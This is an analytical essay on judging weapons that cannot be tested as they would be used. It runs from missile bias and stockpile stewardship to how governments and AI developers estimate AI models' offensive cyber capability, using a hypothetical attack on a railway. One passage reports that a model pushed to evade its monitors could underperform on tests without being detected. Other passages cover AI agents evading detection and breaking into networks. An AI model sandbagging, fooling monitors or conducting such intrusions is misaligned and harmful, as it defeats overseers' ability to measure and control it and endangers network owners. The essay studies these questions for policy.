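AI systems and their targets also change faster than torpedoes or nuclear weapons do. The Mark 14 kept its faults until someone repaired them, so the Navy could apply the results of Lockwood's 1942 tests to nearly every torpedo it had. Nuclear weapons change somewhat more. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, the warhead of the missile that succeeded Polaris, some original suppliers had gone out of business, so the laboratory had to replace certain materials. The yield fell short, and the designers could not explain why.

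Any update from Arland's supplier could bring a change on that scale. The command could repeat its forty practice runs after each update for about $400, if they cost the AISI average. It would also need fresh intelligence to keep the practice network up to date with the railway's repairs.

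## Weapons that cannot be tested as they would be used

Before World War II, the US Navy left the Mark 14 torpedo *untested* to save money, although it could have fired production models at old ships. Nuclear missiles were different, because the US could not fully rehearse an attack on the Soviet Union without carrying one out. A weapon is *untestable* to the extent that nobody can reproduce the conditions of its use beforehand. A state can pay for more tests of an untested weapon, but it has to test an untestable one under other conditions and judge how much the difference matters.

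A state may be unable to test a weapon as it would be used because a test range differs from enemy territory, or because the law forbids the test. The submarine *Ethan Allen*'s shot in 1962 was about as close as the United States came to testing a nuclear missile from launch to explosion, and the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere ruled out another such test.

### Scatter and bias

A long-range missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of a half-hour flight. Cold War warheads then fell freely and could not correct their course. The guidance system measured the missile's acceleration during the burn, but such instruments can't detect gravity, so engineers had to load a model of the Earth's gravity in advance. At the end of the flight, wind and changes in air density pushed the warhead off course.

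If a country fired many such missiles at one target, they would land in a cluster. *Scatter* is the spread of the cluster, and it comes from faults that differ from one missile to the next, such as small imperfections in the gyroscopes. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the cluster's centre that contains half the warheads. *Bias* is the distance from the cluster's centre to the target, and it comes from errors that the missiles share. If a map puts a missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at it will tend to land 20 metres too far south. Because CEP measures only scatter, missiles with a small CEP can still miss consistently.

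Suppose the bias is *b* and the scatter has a standard deviation of *σ* in each direction. The average squared miss is then

*b*² + 2*σ*².

Firing more missiles gives more chances that one will scatter onto the target, but it doesn't reduce the bias *b*, which is a common-mode error. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) compare independent errors in 2,000 warheads to 2,000 rolls of a die, whose average hardly varies. An error common to all the warheads gives "only a single trial", like one roll of the die, which can easily come out badly.

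They worked through a hypothetical Soviet attack that aimed two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos, or hardened underground launchers, that held America's Minuteman missiles. Each warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of its silo to destroy it, and the CEP was about 250 metres. The table gives the share of silos destroyed. "Fratricide" is the damage that the first explosions do to warheads arriving later.

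| Assumptions | No bias | Bias of 90 m | 185 m | 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warhead works | 86% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| 75% of warheads work | 72% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| The same, with light fratricide | 65% | 62% | 56% | 45% |
| The same, with bad luck on accuracy, reliability, yield and silo strength | 45% | 43% | 38% | 31% |

A bias of up to about 100 metres makes little difference. A bias of 280 metres lowers the share of silos destroyed by 23 percentage points if every warhead works, while the failure of a quarter of the warheads lowers it by 14 if there is no bias. The bottom row is pessimistic because several estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Bunn and Tsipis acknowledge that this may be unlikely, and conclude that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the silos.

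Testing could not narrow that range much. The United States fired its test missiles west from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime routes would have been nearly 10,000. Engineers could remove the bias on a test route by adjusting the guidance after each shot, but a wartime route would have different gravity and weather.

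The US Air Force made its tests realistic where it could. It chose missiles at random from those on duty and brought each one to alert in its own silo, counting it as a failure if it didn't respond. It then moved the missile to California and replaced the warheads with instruments. A new model had 25 to 30 test flights at first and five to ten a year afterwards. More flights would have given a better estimate of the scatter but would have done little to measure the bias on the Arctic route. No one had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, or seen how hundreds of explosions would affect the warheads arriving after them.

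### The American dispute over accuracy

In secret testimony in March 1974, since declassified, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that the United States could "never know what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world". He concluded that neither side could be highly confident in a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. This conclusion also suited his policy. He wanted more accurate missiles for limited nuclear attacks, and they were easier to justify if nobody could plausibly use them to start a war.

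By 1980 the question affected the purchase of a new mobile missile, the MX, officially priced at $34 billion. The Carter administration wanted the MX because it feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. That November, an article in The New York Review of Books argued that bias undermined the whole case for the missile. It quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential science adviser, who said that the bias changed whenever the Air Force fired a new model, or an old model over a slightly different range. Nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. A colonel in the Pentagon office for strategic systems replied that gravity and the atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right".

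Garwin and the colonel could both have been right, since Garwin was arguing that nobody could be certain of the bias and the colonel was arguing that it was small. Bunn and Tsipis's figures imply that the disagreement would matter only if the bias could exceed about 100 metres. The article in The New York Review of Books cites an estimate that a strong jet stream alone could push a warhead about 325 metres off course, but an attacker with a good forecast could allow for much of that. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter, because the test results were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

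The argument had little influence on the early decisions. Holland and Hoover's study of the MX debate found that analysts began to discuss the missile's vulnerability in these terms only in 1981 and 1982. One reason may be that military planners prudently assume an enemy's weapons will work. American estimates of Soviet accuracy were cautious from the defender's point of view, but people cited them as if Soviet leaders could count on the same results. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that, even if the Soviet Union could have destroyed the missiles in theory, the outcome was too uncertain to bring it much political gain. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026) still lists bias among the obstacles to such attacks, along with reliability and fratricide.

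### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) studied the dispute over missile accuracy through archives and interviews with guidance engineers, officers and former defence secretaries. He argues that people can reasonably question an accuracy figure because it depends on test ranges, instruments, mathematical models and agreed conventions, though he doesn't claim that the figures were fictitious.

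*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) points out that trust in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. The engineers and analysts who produced the missile accuracy figures knew which assumptions had gone into them and were fairly unsure. Officials who were committed to the missiles but had no part in the testing were much more confident. Opponents of the missiles doubted them most. These included Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, who wanted more bombers. The certainty trough is the dip that the committed officials form on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the testing.

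A reading group's 2007 blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, objects that the graph's horizontal axis combines politics with distance from the tests, since loyal users and critics differ in both. The objection seems right, because Goldwater wasn't necessarily further from the test data than an official who believed in the missiles. It applies less to the left half of the graph, which compares people who broadly support the same weapon.

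Even that half does not always hold. The Bureau of Ordnance, which designed and tested the Mark 14, was far more confident in it than the captains who used it. But the captains had seen their torpedoes fail, while nobody who relied on nuclear missiles had ever fired one in war. The trough may therefore be most likely where a weapon stays unused, because its users get the test score without the testers' reservations and have no experience of using it in war to correct them. Arland's minister, who has read "30 per cent" in a briefing, is in much the same position.

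### Nuclear warheads after 1992

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. It could physically have continued, so a decision rather than a law of nature makes its warheads untestable. Its laboratories replaced the tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship, which builds confidence from several kinds of partial evidence:

- In *surveillance*, technicians take sample warheads from the stockpile, dismantle them and look for ageing or defects.
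- *Component tests* check the non-nuclear parts, such as detonators and electronics.
- *Subcritical experiments* subject small amounts of nuclear material to explosive shocks without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- *Simulations* calculate how the whole warhead would behave, and scientists check them against records of past nuclear tests.

The laboratories combine this evidence using a method called the quantification of margins and uncertainties. They identify conditions that the warhead must meet to work. For example, the first stage has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the gap between the energy they expect and the minimum required. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off the two estimates might be. If *M*/*U* is comfortably above 1, the warhead should work even if the estimates are rather poor.

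Suppose, in invented units, that the first stage is expected to release 10 and the second needs 7, so *M* is 3. If *U* is 1.5, the ratio is 2. Years later, ageing has lowered the expected release to 8.5 and made it harder to predict, so *M* is 1.5, *U* is 2 and the ratio is 0.75. The laboratory should then replace a part or raise the margin another way, and it can decide this without predicting the yield exactly. For the same reason, better missiles could make the dispute about accuracy less important. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that halving the CEP would let a Soviet attack destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos, even with some fratricide and bad luck.

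The weak point of the method is *U*. Suppose *M* is 1.8 and two sources of error contribute 1.2 and 0.9 to *U*. If the errors are independent, statisticians usually combine them as √(1.2² + 0.9²), which gives a *U* of 1.5 and an *M*/*U* of 1.2. If the errors may have a common cause, it is safer to add them, which gives a *U* of 2.1 and an *M*/*U* of 0.86. The warhead passes in the first case and fails in the second. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the weapons laboratories differed in how they understood and applied the method.

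*U* also covers only the errors that somebody has thought of. A calculation made in good faith for the W80 could have shown a healthy margin until the low-temperature nuclear test exposed the warhead's fault. Simulations are most reliable for designs close to those tested in past explosions, and each replacement part may move a warhead slightly further from the tested designs. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapon design also depends on judgement that people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. If so, some of that judgement is lost as the scientists who ran nuclear tests retire.

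Defenders of stewardship have good answers to some of these objections. Inspectors found the W47's corroded devices without a nuclear explosion, and a laboratory can limit drift from the original design by copying old parts closely. The designs with problems that Miller and colleagues counted had recently entered service, whereas most such faults in the present stockpile have had decades to be found. Stewardship is therefore more convincing for maintaining an old, well-tested design than for approving a new one.

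### Why doubt might discourage a first strike

Some supporters of a complete ban on nuclear tests accepted that it would reduce confidence in warheads, and argued that this would make war less likely. Their argument has four premises:

1. A first strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, because the survivors can strike back.
2. Retaliation can succeed with only part of the force, since a few dozen warheads could destroy a country's main cities.
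3. Leaders who are considering a first strike will give great weight to the worst plausible outcome.
4. A test ban would reduce both sides' confidence by roughly the same amount.

It follows that the ban would weaken the case for striking first much more than it would weaken the threat to retaliate.

Lower reliability can weaken a first strike much more than it weakens retaliation. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, every warhead that works destroys its silo, and failures are independent. If reliability falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the number of surviving silos rises from about 10 to about 160. The victim also has 150 warheads on submarines, and the same fall in reliability reduces the number that explode from about 135 to about 90, which can still do enormous damage.

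Bunn and Tsipis made a parallel argument about missiles, suggesting that limits on flight tests could stop accuracy from improving enough to make a first strike look tempting. MacKenzie similarly thought such limits might "soften" the facts about accuracy, leaving everyone less sure of them.

An attacker in doubt might use more warheads. This works against independent failures, but it helps much less if the warheads share a bias or interfere with one another. In Bunn and Tsipis's pessimistic case, a third warhead for each silo raised the share destroyed only from 45 to 57 per cent. The attacker would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250.

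The second premise is more vulnerable. It assumes that a predictable fraction of the retaliating force will work, but a fault like the W47's could disable most warheads of one design. A country with several designs on submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles can tolerate that risk. A country with one design and a few submarines may not be able to, especially after losing some submarines in the first strike. Retaliation may also have to destroy specific targets. If the United States promised to answer an attack on an ally by destroying particular military bases, doubt about its weapons would weaken that promise more than a threat against cities.

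The fourth premise could also fail if one side tests in secret or already has heavier, simpler warheads with larger margins. The third premise requires leaders to know about the doubt, but if the certainty trough is real, those who order an attack may be more confident than the people who tested the weapons. The argument therefore holds best between two countries that have large and varied forces, similar uncertainties and leaders who listen to their engineers.

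### Stuxnet and its replica

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a cyber weapon rehearsed on a copy of its target. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested it at the Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. The report relied heavily on unnamed experts and officials, and neither Israel nor the United States, the two suspected creators, has publicly confirmed it.

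If the report is accurate, the attackers were unusually lucky in their target. Iran's centrifuges followed a Pakistani design that a smuggling network had also sold to Libya. Libya surrendered its equipment after abandoning its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, so intelligence services could study the same kind of machine. The rehearsal could show whether the program would break the centrifuges once it controlled them (*e* in the formula for Arland's railway operation), which was probably the hardest part to judge from theory.

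Testing Stuxnet on a room full of centrifuges was much less useful for predicting how it would reach the plant, how far it would spread or how long the Iranians would take to notice it. It later turned up on many thousands of computers elsewhere, and a security company in Belarus identified it in 2010. It did them little harm because its developers had restricted the damaging part to a particular arrangement of equipment. Analysts still disagree about how much it delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

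The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that software becomes reliable only through operational use, and that even a slight change in conditions may bring new errors. The paper is about missile defence, where a huge system has to work at the first attempt. Stuxnet is a partial counterexample, since it was a much narrower program and did destroy centrifuges. But researchers later found several versions of it, released over several years, so the attackers may have been correcting it in use. Missile planners had no such opportunity, whereas a cyber command can test some parts of an operation on the real target, at the risk of revealing it.

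### When a replica is good enough

The reasoning about margins suggests that a replica is good enough if its differences from the target are too small to change the result. Suppose Arland's agent takes over the server on the practice network in 20 minutes. The railway's night shift reviews its alerts once an hour, and the agent would begin just after a review, so Arland has a margin of 40 minutes. The replica's equipment is similar enough if the differences might slow the agent by 10 minutes, but not if they might slow it by an hour.

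Arland can vary the replica to find out which differences matter. Suppose its spies have narrowed the railway's monitoring software to three products. Arland runs the agent 100 times against each, and the agent finishes unnoticed in 18, 17 and 3 per cent of runs. Arland therefore needs to find out whether the railway uses the third product, but if it doesn't, Arland need not learn which of the other two it uses.

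This kind of trial matters more for an AI agent than it did for Stuxnet's fixed code. An agent can work around an unexpected password prompt that would stop an ordinary program, so a small mistake in the replica may matter less. But the same flexibility makes the agent harder to predict, because one unfamiliar machine may lead it to take a different route through the network, with different effects on the trains.

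Varying the replica can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share. If Arland's engineers wrongly believe that trains stop when the signalling server fails, they will build every version that way. The agent could then succeed in every version and still fail to stop the real trains.

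## What developers know and what government cyber agencies know

Arland's engineers could correct their mistake about the trains by talking to someone who has worked in the railway's signal boxes. That person couldn't tell them how much more their AI model might do with a better scaffold, though the company that trained it might have a good idea. Arland needs both kinds of knowledge to estimate its usable capability, and no single organisation has both.

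### What developers can see

A developer knows what it trained a model on, so it can judge better than any customer whether a test's answers were in the training data. It also has models that no customer has used. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. A government could have tested Sol for months without learning that the other model existed.

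Most customers get a model with its safeguards switched on. The hacking results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from the version of Astra available through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, rather than the ordinary product. When OpenAI used trick prompts to ask for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. A government that tested only the ordinary product might see more refusals and wrongly conclude that the model was less skilled at hacking.

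Developers can also see what a large budget produces. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for flaws, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run in advance. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a customer who pays for ten runs has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

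When people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can study their methods in the logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes these logs as the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, and Anthropic has used its logs to compile a database of attack techniques. Logs don't cover anyone who runs downloaded weights. An attacker can also split a job between several providers so that none sees all of it.

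A developer may even know which exploits will soon stop working. In April more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched, and the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. An agency could be saving one of those flaws for an operation without knowing that a patch was coming.

### What agencies can see

The US National Security Agency gathers intelligence through wiretaps, undersea cables and corporate partnerships, and it also attacks foreign networks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. An agency with such sources may know which monitoring software a railway uses and whether a password stolen last year still works, and it may already have access to the railway's network. MeriTalk reported that Nick Polk, a White House budget office official responsible for federal cybersecurity,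 said in May 2026 that attackers still have to get into a network first. A developer's tests can't show whether an agency already has that access.

Agencies also know what standard an operation must meet, which may differ from a benchmark's. ExploitGym is a set of 898 repaired flaws for which a model has to write working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, or 17 per cent, using the flaw that the testers intended. Including the times it got in through another flaw raises the total to 226, or 25 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant to an intruder, who can use any way in. But the testers had turned off some standard protections, and an agency may know that its target has them turned on. Its minister may also set conditions that ExploitGym does not test, such as that the trains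 stop at six on Tuesday, that ambulances keep running and that nobody traces the attack to Arland.

### Combining the two

Arland's estimates for the four stages of its railway operation put the overall chance of success between 4 and 61 per cent. Suppose the developer now tells Arland that, with the developer's help, the agent would take over the server 60 per cent of the time. This fixes *s* at 60 per cent and narrows the range to between 7 and 43 per cent. If Arland's spies instead establish that the probabilities for the other three stages are 70, 60 and 80 per cent, but *s* could still be anything from 30 to 85 per cent, the range is 10 to 29 per cent. With both sets of facts, Arland would put the overall chance of success at 20 per cent.

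Intelligence on the target helps more in this example because three of the four numbers depend on it. If Arland already knew the railway well but had just acquired an unfamiliar model, it would learn more from the developer.

Developers and agencies can learn some facts only by working together. The chance of staying hidden, *u*, depends on how noisily the agent behaves and on what the railway's software detects. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate in simulated multi-stage operations was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol, but on evasion tasks Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. OpenAI can conclude that Astra is hardly better than Sol at evading detection in those tests, but someone would have to run Astra against the railway's monitoring software to learn whether it could get past the railway's night shift.

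### Anthropic's surprise over Mythos

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced another model, Mythos Preview. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

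Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues say the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Developers can expect a model that gets better at coding to get better at hacking, so Anthropic may have expected the skills to improve. But the lack of special training suggests that Anthropic could not have predicted the size of the jump from its training plans. It had to test the finished model, as a government would.

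Anthropic's tests were also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of the benchmarks Anthropic had been using, and Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it at release. Academic researchers soon produced two harder ones, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, across two versions of the test. By 1 September, Astra had a perfect score. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. Still, in under four months the new benchmark was no longer much use to the leading developers.

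Cheng and colleagues also warn that misjudging a model has worse consequences as models improve. Anthropic used a fairly simple scaffold in its search for new flaws, so even its impressive April results were a lower bound on what the model could do.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's knowledge of its model Astra changed within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's top level of cyber capability. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met it.

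The first and last of these statements need different kinds of evidence. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests had not shown Astra's capability to be below Critical, which is always hard to show. To say that Astra meets the threshold, OpenAI needed test successes showing that Astra's capability was at or above it.

Because of its suspicion about ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public between June and August. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better than Sol on this test while using far fewer tokens, and that it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

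Irregular's results make OpenAI's finding less certain. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both accounts can be true, because the targets differed and OpenAI's experts may have been better at getting results from their own model. But one way to meet OpenAI's definition requires working exploits for "many" hardened systems, and the company has publicly described only a few. OpenAI's finding is plausible, but outsiders can't yet confirm it.

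Irregular specialises in testing these models, but its difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to which tasks Sol would find difficult. Sol solved 14 per cent of the "Easy" challenges and 17 per cent of the "Hard" ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a plainer mistake by OpenAI, which set up the medical benchmark HealthBench wrongly and corrected Astra's published scores on 22 September.

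A developer may not be able to tell whether a model's low score is genuine, even by reading the model's reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it does mean that a developer can't rely on those monitors to catch a model that deliberately underperforms.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

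A company may want to impress buyers with what its AI can do. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to make AI available on its classified systems. A reputation for powerful hacking tools probably helps in that market. The same company has reasons to play down its AI's hacking ability to regulators. It may also be tempted to underrate its models in its own assessments, because a high rating under its own rules can delay a release.

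OpenAI's Critical rating is somewhat more believable because the company gave something up when it held back parts of Astra's development and restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI also had reasons to avoid a lower rating. It would have been awkward so soon after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a Critical rating signals to military buyers that the model is powerful.

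Anthropic acknowledged that some of its claims about Mythos would be hard to verify, since describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. It therefore published hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash. This doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that the examples Anthropic chose were typical.

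Agencies have reasons to hide their findings from companies as well as from rivals. If the NSA told Anthropic about a better way to attack with Mythos, the company might offer the method to other customers or train the model to refuse it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's. Reporting a flaw to Microsoft would protect American networks, but the NSA would lose a way into foreign networks that run the same software. An agency may also overstate its results to ministers to help its budget, or understate them to avoid orders that it couldn't carry out.

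Outsiders can check some of what companies say. Anthropic gave its ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Security contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview to 89 per cent of 198 flaws, though Anthropic was paying them. An agency can run its own tests on a company's model only if the company gives it access, and the company can't inspect tests run on a classified network. A minister who gets only the headline figure from each side may well be in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

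### What each side has disclosed

Companies have published success rates, costs and many details of their tests, but they have withheld most of the flaws they found and much about how they train their models. Government testers such as AISI have also published detailed results. The agencies that carry out cyber operations have said far less. At the event in May, Polk said officials were still working out the full implications of the leading models. Lorrie King, of the White House cyber office, said that companies' "capabilities, ingenuity, and insight often outpace governments". The most specific public claims about tests by US intelligence agencies are still Senator Warner's second-hand account of Mythos on classified systems and the anonymous official's milder version.

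The NSA has not published a success rate for AI against a foreign target, and would have reason to keep one secret. Outsiders can therefore estimate *s* for some models but have to guess the other three numbers. Public debate about AI and cyber operations relies heavily on test scores from companies and government testers, partly because little other data is available.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

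In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos and adapt the model to particular tasks. Such an arrangement could combine the developer's knowledge with the agency's. If Arland's operators told a visiting engineer that the agent kept abandoning the server after 40 minutes, she might recognise a fault in how the scaffold stores its notes and fix it that afternoon, without needing to know that the server belonged to a railway. If her repair raised *s* from 30 to 60 per cent, the operation's chance of success would double to 20 per cent.

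The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment, according to TechSpot. Several other outlets repeated the Financial Times story, so they add no independent support. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had separately reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos, though it couldn't establish how the agency was using it.

Accounts of the offensive work also vary. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the agency is using the model for such operations, while TechRepublic says the agency has begun to explore this. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or what "adapting" the model involves. Adapting could mean writing better prompts or training the model further, and further training could change its capability much more.

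If the report is true, the NSA probably has a better idea of what Mythos can do than an agency that only bought access. But the NSA may also have given up some independence, because engineers from the company that sells a model could be as slow to accept its faults as the Bureau of Ordnance was with its torpedo. Secrecy rules may stop the engineers from telling colleagues at Anthropic what they have seen, in which case Anthropic couldn't use it to improve its own tests. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the NSA's parent department at the time, so the agency couldn't be sure of keeping the engineers' help.

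### States without a leading developer

Britain relies on American companies for the most capable models, but AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and others give the British government its own measurements of what these models can do. The tests don't give it the right to use the models in an attack.

Most other governments know less. By June Anthropic was extending access to Mythos to around 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, mainly so that they could find flaws in their own software. A bank with access might therefore know more about the model than its country's cyber command does.

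A government can instead download a model. According to Semafor, the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading systems, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that attackers could make up for a weaker model by running it longer or building a specialised scaffold. The government would have to learn how to do this without the developer's engineers. It also couldn't be sure how far it trailed a rival with access to unreleased models.

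### China

China has strong AI developers, and several publish their models' weights, so its agencies can run capable models such as GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The agencies may also get unreleased models and advice from the companies, as the NSA reportedly does from Anthropic.

Outsiders don't know how Chinese intelligence and military agencies test AI models, what results they get, whether company engineers work inside the agencies, or whether the agencies see models before release. The public evidence comes from attacks that somebody detected. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers used Claude, an American model, so Anthropic may have learned more about their methods than any Chinese developer did. In August 2026 Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack by suspected China-linked groups. Just Security cites an analysis by the Israeli company Dream, which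 claimed that the attackers' agents ran in open-source scaffolds. Such scaffolds can work with many models, so this doesn't show that the attackers used a Chinese one.

A third case comes second-hand from *The Right Answer to AI-Enabled Hacking Is Defensive Overmatch*, a partisan newsletter. It says Microsoft reported in October that a China-aligned group had used an AI hacking tool against hundreds of organisations. If so, China-aligned hackers can operate such tools on a large scale, but that doesn't establish whether any Chinese agency could predict the result of its next operation.

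Chinese developers that publish their models' weights don't get logs from the downloaded copies. They may therefore know less than Anthropic does about what hackers have managed to do with their models, and may have less to tell their government. A Chinese agency that runs such a model offline would know its own methods and results, but it wouldn't learn from the developer what other users had achieved.

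## Government access and testing, and what they can settle

US federal law doesn't require AI developers to show the government a new model before releasing it. Officials get early access through voluntary arrangements involving the NSA and a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. How much either body can tell a president about the country's offensive capability depends on how long the testers have the model, what they are allowed to do with it and whether anyone checks their work.

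### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, but must consult several other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

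Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. That release may come well before the public one.

An earlier version of the order would have set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

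A separate clause bars officials from treating the framework as authority for a compulsory licence or approval. But the NSA can designate a model without its developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.

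The access also comes with conditions on confidentiality and use. The order lets the NSA test a model that a company offers, but it doesn't entitle the agency to keep the model or use it against a foreign network.

### The framework since August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over it with developers the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the staff did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

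In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that he didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, and that his remarks didn't show that the programme was fully operational.

Later announcements have concerned other work. In October the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre published guidance on handling AI agents that break out of their assigned tasks, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met in early December with companies that had signed a separate White House safety accord, and that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the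 month. Neither announcement names a model that the NSA has designated or tested under the order, so the agency may have tested several since August or none.

The White House also told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download. The NSA can still download such a model on the day of its release and test it for years, but the government loses the head start that earlier testing would give it. If a hosted model tests badly, the company can delay its release or add filters, whereas nobody can recall weights that rivals have already copied. A test before release would therefore be most valuable for the open-weight models that the programme leaves out, at least those from American companies. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit theirs anyway.

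### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a longer public record. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

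By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the centre's parent institute, adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems and after a model's release, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

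The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). For hacking tests, staff are probably the scarcer of the two, since Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD would have cost less than 0.2 per cent of the centre's annual budget.

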